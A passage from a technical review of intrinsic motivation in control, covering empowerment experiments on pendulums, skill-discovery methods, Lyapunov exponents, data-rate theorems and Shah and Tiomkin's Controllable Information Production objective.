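*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* tested all three objectives on this pendulum, with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The horizon was half a second, in steps of a thousandth of a second. The agent knew the equations of motion and always applied the torque that led to the highest score.

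The agent brought the pendulum upright after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment, and after about 10 seconds with each of the other two objectives. In all three cases, it first pushed at full strength to build up energy, then held the pendulum at the top with very small torques. The three maps of scores over angle and speed looked alike, and they resembled the value function that optimal control produces when a designer rewards the upright position directly.

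Ordinary empowerment also worked on two harder systems. One was a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The agent raised both links from hanging and balanced them during a 30-second run. The other was a 1-kilogram pole on a 10-kilogram cart. The agent could push only the cart, and it brought the pole upright during a 20-second run. The comparison of the three objectives, however, used only the single pendulum.

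The timing of the source and target therefore made little difference on that pendulum. All three objectives draw on the same matrix, and the upright position amplifies pushes strongly in each part of it. But the experiment changed only when the agent acted and observed, always with the motor's torque as the source and the pendulum's state as the target. A simulated pendulum has no lamps or tones to choose between, so the experiment barely tests the choice of variables that Shah and Tiomkin object to.

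The four researchers doubt that empowerment alone could be a general control strategy, because it leads the agent only to the few states most sensitive to its actions. They propose combining it with goals specific to each problem, which would explicitly reintroduce the designer's knowledge.

### Horizon, noise and power

The reported pendulum experiments also used only one horizon, noise level and power budget, though the researchers did check that the empowerment values converged as they made the time step smaller.

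The pendulum's equations show how much the horizon can matter. After half a second, the effect of a push is eight times as large at the top as at the bottom. After a twentieth of a second, it is only 2.5% larger, so an agent with such a short horizon would have little reason to prefer one position to the other. After three seconds, the upright pendulum amplifies a push by a factor of about 6,000, so the linear approximation holds only for very small pushes.

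Klyubin and colleagues' maze shows the same dependence without this approximation. Its cells scored differently at ten steps but would all have scored the same at 100.

The calculation works only if the model includes sensor noise. In the pendulum, random torques affect the motion in the same way as the motor's torque, so the dynamics amplify both equally. If these torques were the only noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would be the same in every state, and the agent would have no gradient to follow. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* therefore adds noise to the final observation, which determines how finely the agent can distinguish outcomes.

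Changing this resolution can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose that in state A, a push of one unit shifts the outcome by 2 units in either of two independent directions. In state B, the same push shifts it by 3 units in one direction and 1 unit in the other. With a power budget of 1, water-filling gives:

| Variance of sensor noise | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.65 bits | 7.24 bits |
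| 10 | 0.26 bits | 0.46 bits |

With the fine sensor, both directions carry a lot of information and the agent goes to A. With the coarse sensor, the best plan for B puts all the power into its strongest direction, and the agent goes to B. A larger power budget has the same effect as a finer sensor, because the result depends only on the ratio of power to noise. When the agent has a single motor and considers a single push, there is only one direction, so uniform sensor noise can't change how the states rank.

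Jung and colleagues found such settings by trial and error. They also changed the source by adding a balancing controller to the acrobot's actions, which clearly put knowledge of the desired result into the action set.

### Poses or walking

Skill discovery provides the best evidence that the choice of target changes behaviour. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN and DADS on the simulated four-legged ant with no hand-picked features. Both methods learned to pose in place. With the ant and the half cheetah, the robot ended closer to its starting state than it did under random actions.

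Mutual information stays the same when a variable is stretched or squeezed, so small differences can score as highly as large ones, as with the four finger positions. Poses are also easier to learn and recognise, so training tends to settle on them.

The usual remedy is to show the discriminator only the robot's $x$ and $y$ position, so that the agent has to move across the floor to make its skills distinguishable. Designers often hide the position from the policy as well, which encourages the robot to keep moving in the same way wherever it is. Park and colleagues tested variants that made both changes, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting what the discriminator sees. It does show that the same basic objective can lead to posing or to walking, depending on how the designer treats the $x$ and $y$ coordinates. Designers single out these coordinates because they want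 the robot to walk.

Eysenbach and colleagues call this supervision. When they gave DIAYN's discriminator the ant's centre of mass, the resulting skills helped more in a task where the ant had to visit five waypoints in order.

Robot arms need similar help. According to *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), earlier methods mostly fail to learn to handle objects unless the discriminator sees only the object's three position coordinates. The paper's method performs about as well without this restriction as the best earlier method does with it. A better objective can therefore replace some of the designer's knowledge, but the new method still performs better with the restriction than without it.

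### Replacing the variable with a distance

Park and colleagues' own solution gives up mutual information. Their agent receives the reward

$$r_t=\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z,\qquad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

where $z$ is now a direction and $\phi$ is a learned map of the states. The agent earns more the further it moves across the map in direction $z$. Because the map may not stretch distances, it can only cover a lot of ground there by changing its actual state a lot. With no hand-picked position features, the ant learned to travel in almost all directions, and went further than it did under DIAYN or DADS with those features.

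The designer no longer has to name the coordinates but must decide what counts as a long distance, because there is no natural way to compare a metre of travel with a radian of bend in a leg. Park and colleagues rescaled each part of the state by how much it had varied in 10,000 runs of a random policy, and acknowledge that the shape of the rescaled space still affects the skills. When $z$ could vary continuously, the ant mostly learned to travel, since position was the easiest part of its state to change by a large amount. On the robot arms, they still restricted every method to the target object.

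Recent methods often require more human choices. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) starts from a state that someone has already divided into variables and trains each skill to change only chosen ones. With DIAYN, Variational Intrinsic Control and Park and colleagues' method, an agent could then reach about three times as many different final states using the same number of skills in sequence. This figure reflects two changes, however, because the new reward also penalises side effects on the other variables.

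In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) have the designer divide a four-legged robot's state into parts and pick an objective for each. They found that METRA, which rewards distance in a learned space, worked best for position, while DIAYN worked better for orientation, which is bounded. The designer also supplies the robot's symmetries, a reward for standing safely and penalties for straining the joints. The robot learned in simulation, and on real hardware it could walk while pitching or duck while turning. The method works in practice, but it depends on a designer who knows a great deal about what the robot should do.

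Even the usual measure of success favours certain variables. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) scores its ant by counting the floor cells that 48 sampled skills visit, so an ant that learned 48 different ways to roll over in place would score almost nothing. The count excludes cells more than 30 units from the centre along either axis, because the later tasks place no goals there.

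### The size of the network

When a neural network estimates the objective, the designer must also choose the network's capacity. Shah and Tiomkin argue that a curious agent with a powerful predictor soon runs out of surprises, while one with a weak predictor may fixate on fast, uncontrolled motion that it can never predict. The argument is plausible, but they report no measurements in which only the predictor's size changes. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DIAYN needed policy and value networks with 300 hidden units, instead of the usual 128, to learn many diverse skills. However, they give no figures for the difference, and the finding does not concern the discriminator, which is the network that supplies the reward.

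### Does the body already choose?

A defender of empowerment can reply that nobody has to pick the variables, because the agent's body determines them. The source is everything the agent can do, and the target is everything it can sense. Aubret and colleagues describe empowerment this way, and hold that an intrinsically motivated agent must have no prior idea of what its observations mean. "All motors" and "all sensors" meet this condition because neither description contains information about a task, unlike "the position of the cup".

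In the two-room example, a robot with a camera and a microphone would count lamps and tones together. It would go to the second room, where its buttons have more influence in total, and the designer would not have to choose between sight and hearing.

This is a good answer for ordinary empowerment on a physical robot. The limits and noise of the motors and sensors also partly determine the power and resolution, but the resulting values may not be useful. Too little noise makes all states score alike, so a designer whose robot has very precise sensors may have to treat them as noisier in the calculation. The designer must also choose how far ahead the controller looks, because a pendulum's construction, for example, doesn't determine that this should be half a second.

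The reply is weaker in simulation, where the programmer writes the agent's body. When Klyubin and colleagues left the pushable box's position out of the sensor reading, the agent no longer had any reason to approach the box. In such a world, a programmer who chooses the sensor is also choosing the target.

The reply mostly fails for skill discovery. The source is a skill label, which is not part of any body, and the designer decides the number of labels and how often the agent draws each. The body could supply the target if the discriminator received the full state, but in that setting Park and colleagues' ant learned to strike poses, and designers chose position features to get it to walk.

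## How does a dynamical system produce information, and what does feedback change?

Information production is the rate at which a system's motion makes initially indistinguishable states distinguishable. It describes a single system, whereas information transmission needs a source and a target. The system can be deterministic, as long as nearby states move apart fast enough that a coarse sensor eventually detects differences that were too small for it at the start.

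The standard example is the doubling map. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles the number and drops the whole part:

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t \bmod 1$$

Suppose a sensor reports only whether $x$ is in the left or the right half of the range. Runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 give the same readings at first. The gap between the states doubles at every step, and after seven steps they are 0.400 and 0.528, so the readings differ for the first time.

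In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the leading one. The sensor reads the leading digit, so $T$ readings give the first $T$ digits of the starting point. If all starting points are equally likely, the earlier digits don't help predict the next one, so each reading provides exactly one new bit. The readings are informative only to an observer who doesn't already know the starting point with perfect precision.

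### Counting the histories a sensor can tell apart

Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy turns this into a definition that applies to any dynamical system $g$ with a distribution over states that the motion leaves unchanged. For the doubling map, that is the uniform distribution. The definition is

$$h_{KS}(g)=\sup_{\xi}\;\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,H\left(\bigvee_{t=0}^{T-1}g^{-t}\xi\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a partition of the states into a finite number of cells, like the sensor's two halves. The term $g^{-t}\xi$ groups starting states by the cell they will occupy after $t$ steps. The symbol $\bigvee$ combines these groupings, so two starting states share a group only if they produce the same readings at every step. $H$ is the entropy of the resulting groups, and dividing by $T$ gives the information per step.

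If the interval is divided into two halves, the doubling map has $2^T$ equally likely records of length $T$, so each record carries $T$ bits, or 1 bit per step. With four quarters, the first reading gives 2 bits and each later one adds 1, so the long-run rate is the same. But if one cell is the first quarter and the other is everything else, a single reading has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the rate is at most 0.81 bits per step. The formula uses the supremum of the rate over all partitions, so nobody has to choose a sensor.

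Motion alone does not produce information. If each step turns a circle by a fixed angle, the distance between two points never changes. If each reading records only which half of the circle a point is in, $T$ readings can separate at most $2T$ groups of starting points. A thousand readings therefore yield at most 11 bits in total, and the average per step falls towards zero as $T$ grows.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* describes the same quantity in terms of uncertainty. If a system's motion preserves volume, the entropy of its exact distribution never changes. If the distribution is instead described using cells of finite size, its entropy usually increases, because the cells leave out fine detail about how nearby paths separate. For many systems, Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is the typical rate of that increase.

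### Lyapunov exponents and Pesin's theorem

Nobody can try every partition of a robot's states, so in practice researchers measure how fast small disturbances grow. Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin (2024), in *SuPLE*, define Lyapunov exponents by following a tiny sphere of starting states. The motion stretches the sphere along some axes and squeezes it along others. If $p_i(t)$ is the length of axis $i$ at time $t$, then

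$$\lambda_i=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log_2\frac{p_i(t)}{p_i(0)}$$

The doubling map has one exponent, equal to 1 bit per step, because every small interval doubles in length.

In a chaotic system that wanders over its whole range, almost every starting point gives the same exponents, so they would give an agent no reason to prefer one state to another. Nguyen and colleagues therefore stop the calculation after a finite time, which makes the values depend on the starting state. An agent can use these values as a reward, but someone again has to choose the time horizon.

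Pesin's theorem links growth to entropy. Under certain conditions, Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy equals the sum of the positive exponents:

$$h_{KS}(g)=\Lambda^+(g)=\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\lambda_i$$

Shah and Tiomkin give the conditions. In plainer terms, they are:

- The states form a smooth, bounded space (a compact manifold).
- The map is twice continuously differentiable and so is its inverse.
- The unchanging distribution is ergodic, meaning that it does not split into separate parts that the system never moves between.
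- Along the directions that stretch, the distribution has a density. It does not pile up on isolated points.

The doubling map breaks the second condition, since 0.1 and 0.6 both map to 0.2, but the direct calculation still gives 1 bit on both sides. Breaking the last condition, as an ordinary pendulum does, has more serious effects.

### The pendulum at the top

Take a frictionless pendulum 1 metre long. For a small angle $\delta$ away from rest, gravity gives

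$$\ddot\delta=-\frac gl\,\delta\;\;\text{(hanging)},\qquad \ddot\delta=+\frac gl\,\delta\;\;\text{(upright)}$$

A one-metre pendulum hanging down swings back and forth about every two seconds when disturbed. The disturbance neither grows nor dies away, so both Lyapunov exponents are zero. When the pendulum is upright, a disturbance has one part that grows as $e^{\sqrt{g/l}\,t}$ and another that shrinks at the same rate. With $g=9.81$ metres per second squared, the rate is $\sqrt{9.81}\approx3.13$ per second, so the growing part becomes about 23 times as large every second. A pendulum that starts at rest one hundredth of a degree from vertical reaches 10 degrees after about 2.4 seconds. Starting ten times closer to vertical delays this by only 0.74 seconds.

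The pendulum is unstable when upright, but it is not chaotic. After it falls, it swings round and repeats the same motion. Two swings with slightly different energies have slightly different periods, so they drift apart in proportion to time, too slowly to give a positive Lyapunov exponent. Chaos needs continued stretching within bounds, as in the doubling map, which stretches the range and folds it back over itself at every step. Someone who watches which way the pendulum falls learns about its initial tilt once, but does not keep getting new bits.

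If the pendulum rests exactly at the top, every sensor gives the same reading forever, so its Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is zero, even though its positive exponent is 3.13 nats (4.52 bits) per second. Pesin's theorem does not apply because all the probability is on a single point. The exponent is positive because states near that point would move apart, but the system never occupies those states, so they add nothing to the entropy.

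### Growth with and without feedback

For an agent that acts, the growth rate also depends on how its actions respond to a disturbance. Let the system follow $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the control. Write $f_x$ for the Jacobian with the control held fixed, $f_u$ for the corresponding effect of a small change in the control, and $\pi_x$ for how a small change in the state alters the control that the policy picks. One step then multiplies a small disturbance by

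$$J^{\text{open}}=f_x,\qquad J^{\text{closed}}=f_x+f_u\,\pi_x$$

The open-loop and closed-loop exponents measure how fast the product of these Jacobians grows along a trajectory. The open-loop rate applies when we record the controls from one run and replay them from a slightly different starting state.

Suppose a motor balances a 1-kilogram version of the pendulum by applying a torque of $-20\delta-5\dot\delta$ newton-metres. Disturbances then follow $\ddot\delta=-10.19\,\delta-5\dot\delta$ and die away at a rate of 2.5 per second. The closed-loop exponents are both negative, so the sum of the positive ones is zero. If the pendulum is exactly at the top, the recorded torque is zero. Replaying it does not stop a fall, so the open-loop rate is still 3.13 per second. Feedback can also make disturbances grow faster, as with a torque of $+20\delta$, which would raise the closed-loop rate to 5.46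 per second.

| System | Sum of positive exponents | Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling map | 1 bit per step | 1 bit per step |
| Pendulum hanging | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum upright, open loop | 4.52 bits per second | 0 |
| Pendulum upright, closed loop | 0 | 0 |

Under a fixed policy, the agent and its world follow the same rule at every step, so the closed-loop system can have a Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. Shah and Tiomkin point out that a recorded control sequence generally gives a different rule at each step, which the entropy's definition does not cover. They therefore define open-loop production directly as the sum of positive exponents along the trajectory, which is the rate their agent maximises. In the third row of the table, the control is constant and the entropy exists, but it differs from the growth rate. "Information production" in their open-loop sense therefore measures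 instability, and it equals an entropy rate only in some systems.

### What a sighted controller gains

Touchette and Lloyd connect feedback to information by asking how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. The system starts in state $X$, the controller picks an action $C$, and the system moves to $X'$. A blind controller picks $C$ independently of $X$. A sighted one has some mutual information $I(X;C)$ with the state. The reduction in entropy is $\Delta H=H(X)-H(X')$, and the theorem limits it:

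$$\Delta H_{\text{sighted}}\;\le\;\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}+I(X;C)$$

Each bit the controller has about the state is therefore worth at most one extra bit of reduction. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* contains a short proof:

1. Once a sighted controller has picked action $c$, it is in the same position as a blind controller facing the narrower distribution $p(x|c)$. So $H(X'|c)\ge H(X|c)-\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
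2. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X'|C)\ge H(X|C)-\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$.
3. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X')\ge H(X'|C)$.
4. Subtracting from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, because $H(X)-H(X|C)$ is the mutual information.

Their example is a single bit that a controller can leave alone or flip. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a controller that can't see the bit can't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gets 0.53 bits of information about the state and removes exactly 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

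The theorem covers one step with a fixed set of actions. The blind maximum runs over every possible starting distribution as well as every action, because an observation can leave the controller with a distribution very different from the original. The limit is therefore loose in systems where a blind action would work very well from some other distribution. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, since a controller can observe the state perfectly and have no action that affects it. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, because a controller that always turns the bit into 1 scores as well as one that always turns it into 0. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions.

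Touchette and Lloyd applied their result to a chaotic system, the logistic map $x_{t+1}=r\,x_t(1-x_t)$, where a controller adjusts $r$ slightly to hold the state near an unstable target. If every available action stretches the distribution, then even with the best controller that lacks a sensor, uncertainty about the state grows at each step by the smallest exponent among the actions. A controller with a sensor needs at least that much information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. At $r=3.7825$ the exponent is 0.41 nats, or 0.59 bits, so the controller cannot confine the state to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the resolution of its sensor.

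The simulations covered about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets. With a sensor that rounded its readings, the results were all above the predicted limit and fairly close to it. With Gaussian sensor noise, they were much further away. But the predicted limit uses an exponent averaged over the map's free chaotic motion, while the real limit depends on the open-loop rate along the trajectory the controlled system follows. A controlled state stays near the target, where the map stretches small intervals by $r-2$, or 1.78 for this target, so the real limit is stricter than 1.5.

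### How many bits it takes to stay upright

The data-rate theorem concerns a different setting, where a sensor sends messages to a controller over a channel with a limited rate. For a linear system, let $a_i$ be the factors by which disturbances in its natural directions grow at each step, which are the eigenvalues of its matrix. The number of bits per step, $R$, that the channel must carry to stabilise the system is

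$$R\;\ge\;\sum_{|a_i|>1}\log_2|a_i|$$

Stable directions add nothing to the sum. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) credits the earliest work on this result to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and notes that others have since proved it for many kinds of noise and stability. For a linear system, the sum equals the open-loop growth rate, $\Lambda^+$, in bits.

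Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, give a counting argument for a system with a single growth factor $a$. Suppose the sensor can send one of $M$ messages per step. After $n$ steps there are at most $M^n$ different histories of messages, and so at most $M^n$ different combined effects of the controls. Each of these can bring the state into an interval of width $w$ only from starting points that fill a width of $w/a^n$. If the density of starting points is never higher than $d$, the chance of ending in the interval is at most

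$$M^n\cdot\frac{w}{a^n}\cdot d$$

When $M$ is smaller than $a$, this falls to zero, however clever the controller is.

They also prove that the smallest whole number greater than $a$ is a sufficient number of messages, even when random shocks have no upper limit. If $a=1.5$, two messages are enough, so the sensor can send a single bit per step. Suppose the state is known to be within 10 units of zero, and no shock is larger than 1. The sensor reports only whether the state is positive or negative, which identifies the half of the range that contains it. The controller then pushes the middle of that half to zero. The next state must be within $0.75\times10+1=8.5$ units of zero, the one after that within 7.4, and the bound approaches 4. For unbounded shocks, the sensor sometimes uses its bit to report whether the state has left the expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and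 wider ranges until it finds the state again.

One bit exceeds the theoretical minimum of $\log_2 1.5\approx0.58$ because a fixed set must contain a whole number of messages, in this case two. Nair and Evans had shown that the average rate can approach the minimum if the number of messages varies over time.

The argument requires the starting points to have a density, just as Pesin's theorem requires a density along the stretching directions. Kostina and colleagues give an example without one, in which $a=2.9$, there are no shocks, and the system starts somewhere on the Cantor set, the set left after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The sensor then needs only two possible messages at each step, rather than the three it would need with a density, because the state can only be in the left or right third of the remaining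 range. The system stretches disturbances as fast as before, but each threefold magnification reveals only one bit.

The requirement is stricter when the channel is noisy, because ordinary channel capacity allows long delays for correcting errors, and in an unstable system an old error keeps growing during the delay. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore compares the sum of logarithms with anytime capacity, a stricter measure that requires the chance that an old bit is still decoded incorrectly to fall fast enough over time.

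For nonlinear systems, Kawan and Yüksel report that the same sum, calculated from the linear approximation, gives the smallest information rate that can hold a state at an equilibrium. Keeping the pendulum upright therefore takes at least 4.52 bits per second. With ten readings a second, disturbances grow by a factor of 1.37 between readings, and each reading must supply about 0.45 bits. Swinging the pendulum up is a different problem, and Kawan and Yüksel caution that linear approximations work well for keeping a system near a point but hardly at all for stabilising it from any starting state.

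### Are production and transmission separate?

The data-rate theorem makes it hard to treat the production and transmission of information as opposites. When a controller holds a system at an unstable equilibrium, the minimum rate at which information must pass from the state to the controller equals the open-loop rate. An agent that seeks out such equilibria because disturbances grow fast there, and manages to stay, therefore also needs information from its sensors at a high rate.

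Empowerment measures information passing in the other direction, from the agent's actions to its later state. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) describes the two directions as complementary. One concerns the least information the controller needs about the state to do its job, and the other concerns the most it could transmit to the state through its actions. The upright pendulum scores highly on both, but neither theorem guarantees that the two will agree elsewhere.

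Touchette and Lloyd's theorem ties information production to transmission less closely than the data-rate theorem does. In one second, the upright pendulum stretches a small patch of states 23-fold in one direction and squeezes it 23-fold in another, so the patch's area and the entropy of an exact description stay the same. A controller that only had to stop this entropy from rising would need no information, yet the pendulum would fall. The data-rate theorem counts only the stretching, as does Shah and Tiomkin's sum of positive exponents.

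The quantities are still calculated differently. The open-loop rate comes from $f_x$ alone and doesn't require naming a source or a target. But because it omits $f_u$, it doesn't show whether the controls have any effect. The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller can push against every unstable direction. If the pendulum's motor is unplugged, the open-loop rate at the top is still 3.13 per second, but no number of bits will keep the pendulum there.

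## How can optimal control yield an intrinsic objective?

The open-loop rate describes how fast disturbances would grow if nothing corrected them, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to go where they grow quickly. Shah and Tiomkin turn to optimal control, where a designer specifies a goal and a penalty for effort, and an algorithm finds the controls that minimize the total penalty. They take the equations of such a controller, set aside the part that depends on the goal, and build an objective from the rest.

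### The price of a disturbance

The standard form of the problem puts a price on squared errors and squared effort:

$$J=\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T}(x_t-g_t)^\top c_{xx}\,(x_t-g_t)+\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}u_t^\top c_{uu}\,u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $g_t$ the goal, $u_t$ the control and $T$ the horizon. The weights $c_{xx}$ and $c_{uu}$ set the penalties on errors and effort. The cost-to-go is the lowest total cost from a given state and time onward. It corresponds to the value function in reinforcement learning, except that lower values are better. An algorithm can compute it backwards from the last step.

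As a simple example that is not from the paper, suppose a system has one state variable, with $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, the goal is zero and both weights are 1. Without control, the state doubles at every step.

At the end there is nothing left to decide, and the cost is $\tfrac12x^2$. One step earlier, the controller has to minimise $\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12(2x+u)^2$. The best choice is $u=-x$, which leaves the state where it was. Together with the price of the current error, the total is $\tfrac12\cdot3x^2$. At every earlier step the cost-to-go again has the form $\tfrac12P_tx^2$, where

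$$P_t=1+\frac{4P_{t+1}}{1+P_{t+1}}$$

Starting from 1 and 3, this gives 4, 4.2 and 4.231, and it settles at 4.236. The best control is then $u=-1.618x$, so the next state is $0.382x$. With this feedback, a disturbance that would have doubled at each step instead shrinks to 38% of its size.

The number $P$ is the second derivative of the cost-to-go. With several state variables it becomes a matrix, the value Hessian $V_{xx}$, which measures how steeply the cost rises when something pushes the state off course in each direction. Control theorists call the general rule the Riccati recursion:

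$$V_{xx_t}=c_{xx}+f_x^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_x-f_x^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_u\left(c_{uu}+f_u^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_u\right)^{-1}f_u^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_x$$

As before, $f_x$ and $f_u$ describe how small changes in the state and the control, respectively, affect the next state. The first term is the immediate penalty for the disturbance. The second is the penalty for what the disturbance becomes if the controls don't react, and the third subtracts the amount by which the best reaction reduces the total penalty.

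### What the goal changes

A pendulum or a robot is not linear, so the recursion applies only near a planned path $\bar x_t$ with planned controls $\bar u_t$. Near that path, a small deviation $\delta x_t$ follows

$$\delta x_{t+1}\approx f_x\,\delta x_t+f_u\,\delta u_t$$

with $f_x$ and $f_u$ taken at each point along the way. Shah and Tiomkin assume that the later controls also respond to deviations. Each later step therefore multiplies a disturbance by the closed-loop Jacobian, $f_x+f_u\pi_x$. They put this approximation into the cost, differentiate with respect to the current control and set the result to zero. The best policy is

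$$\pi(x_t)=\bar u_t+d_t+\pi_{x_t}\,\delta x_t$$

$$d_t=-\left(c_{uu}+f_u^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_u\right)^{-1}\left(c_{uu}\bar u_t+f_u^\top V_{x_{t+1}}\right)$$

$$\pi_{x_t}=-\left(c_{uu}+f_u^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_u\right)^{-1}f_u^\top V_{xx_{t+1}}f_x$$

The drift $d_t$ moves the planned path towards lower cost. It contains $V_x$, the slope of the cost-to-go, which depends on the distance to the goal. The feedback term $\pi_x\,\delta x$ corrects deviations from the path. It contains $V_{xx}$ but not $V_x$, and the goal does not appear in the recursion for $V_{xx}$. Shah and Tiomkin call the drift the extrinsic component of the policy and the feedback the intrinsic one.

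The one-variable system shows the same split. With one step left and a goal of $g$, the best control is $u=g/2-x$, which is $5-x$ for a goal of 10 and $10-x$ for a goal of 20. The goal changes the constant term, but if a disturbance raises the state by 1, both controllers lower their control by 1.

This independence is exact in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one the goal still affects the feedback through the path. A pendulum that has to hang at rest needs feedback suited to the bottom of its swing, while one that has to balance upright needs feedback suited to the top, where $f_x$ is different. The approximation also leaves out the curvature of the dynamics. Differential dynamic programming, a related method, keeps that curvature. Its value Hessian includes the slope $V_x$ multiplied by the second derivatives of $f$, so the feedback depends on the goal even when the path is fixed.

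### With and without correction

The value Hessian is the sum of a part that comes from errors and a part that comes from effort. In the example, errors contribute 1.171 and effort 3.065, which add up to 4.236. Shah and Tiomkin drop the effort and keep the recursion for the errors:

$$X_t=c_{xx}+(f_x+f_u\pi_x)^\top X_{t+1}(f_x+f_u\pi_x)$$

They then return to the Riccati recursion and delete its third term, the saving from feedback:

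$$Y_t=c_{xx}+f_x^\top Y_{t+1}f_x$$

So $Y$ measures how much errors would add to the cost if the controller replayed its planned controls and ignored the disturbance. In the example, $Y$ grows from 1 to 5, 21, 85 and so on as the number of steps left increases, reaching about 1.4 million with ten steps left. A disturbance of one unit at that point adds about 700,000 to the cost without correction, but only about 2 with it.

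Over a long horizon, the two matrices grow at the rates from the previous section:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1{2T}\ln\det X_0=\sum_{\lambda_i^{\text{closed}}>0}\lambda_i^{\text{closed}},\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1{2T}\ln\det Y_0=\sum_{\lambda_i^{\text{open}}>0}\lambda_i^{\text{open}}$$

The proof uses Oseledets' theorem, which separates the possible disturbances into directions that each have their own Lyapunov exponent. A disturbance that grows as $e^{\lambda t}$ has a squared size of $e^{2\lambda t}$, which gives the factor of 2. When $\lambda$ is positive, the last few steps dominate the sum of costs. When $\lambda$ is negative, the sum approaches a fixed number, so its logarithm divided by $T$ goes to zero and shrinking directions contribute nothing. The determinant multiplies the contributions of the separate directions, so its logarithm adds up their rates.

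Shah and Tiomkin also prove that the full value Hessian grows at the closed-loop rate. But good feedback usually makes that rate zero, as in the example, where the Hessian levels off at 4.236 however long the horizon is. The open-loop rate appears only in $Y$, which omits the feedback term. It measures the instability that the controller corrects, and the optimal cost does not grow at that rate.

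### How the weights drop out

If the designer's prices affected the two rates, the designer's preferences would come back in through them. In the example they mostly don't. Here the weight on effort is 1 throughout, and the weight on errors varies:

| Weight on errors | Riccati solution | Feedback gain | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.013 | 1.502 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 4.236 | 1.618 | 0.382 |
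| 100 | 103.96 | 1.981 | 0.019 |

Any positive weight produces a controller that shrinks disturbances, so the closed-loop rate is zero in each of the last three rows. The open-loop rate is $\ln2$ in those rows too, because a weight only adds a constant to the logarithm, and that constant divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. With a weight of 1, the estimate from $Y$ is 0.71 after ten steps and 0.693 after a thousand. Multiplying the weight by 1,000 changes these estimates to 1.05 and 0.697.

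The result changes when the weight on errors is zero. The optimal controller then does nothing, so disturbances double at every step. $Y$ is also zero, so its logarithm is undefined.

Shah and Tiomkin require only that the weights be positive semi-definite, so errors in some directions can have zero weight. Their proof replaces the changing weights with a long-run average and moves this average outside the sum, which is not valid in general. The result still holds if the weights stay between two positive limits, because $Y$ then lies between two fixed multiples of the unweighted sum. The designer can therefore choose the weights freely, but it is safest to give errors in every direction some positive weight.

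### January and October

Shah and Tiomkin released the first version of their paper on 30 January 2026, under the title *Controllable Information Production*. In it they defined CIP as the difference between two Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies:

$$\text{CIP}_{\text{January}}=h_{KS}(f^{\text{open}})-h_{KS}(f^{\text{closed}})$$

The first term is the information the system would produce without feedback, and the second is the information it still produces with feedback. A high score requires disturbances that grow fast when left alone but that feedback can suppress. Kiefer similarly interprets empowerment as a wide variety of observations that the agent still keeps under control.

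By 13 October 2026, when the third version appeared under the title *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, the second term had gone:

$$\text{CIP}_{\text{October}}=\sum_{\lambda_i^{\text{open}}>0}\lambda_i^{\text{open}}$$

The October text no longer uses an entropy because the definition of Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy does not generally cover replayed controls. Taken literally, the January formula would also give no score to a pendulum balanced exactly at the top, where the entropy is zero with or without feedback. The correction is incomplete because a proof in the October appendix still uses Pesin's theorem to equate the open-loop sum with an entropy.

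Neither reason explains why Shah and Tiomkin had to drop the closed-loop term. They could have kept the difference by subtracting one sum of exponents from the other. The score is easier to calculate without that term, because it needs only $f_x$ along the path and no feedback gain or costates. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (October 2026), a follow-up that adapts CIP to reinforcement learning, keeps the later definition and presents it as determined by the system's dynamics alone.

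### A disturbance out of reach

In the one-variable example, the open-loop rate is $\ln2$, or 0.69 nats per step, and the closed-loop rate is zero. If both entropies in the January formula stand for sums of positive exponents, the two definitions give the same score in this example and in any linear system where the feedback stabilises every unstable direction. This includes a pole balanced upright on a cart, even though the motor pushes only the cart.

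Neither version of the paper works through a case where they disagree, but it is easy to construct one. Add a second variable that the control cannot reach:

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=3y_t$$

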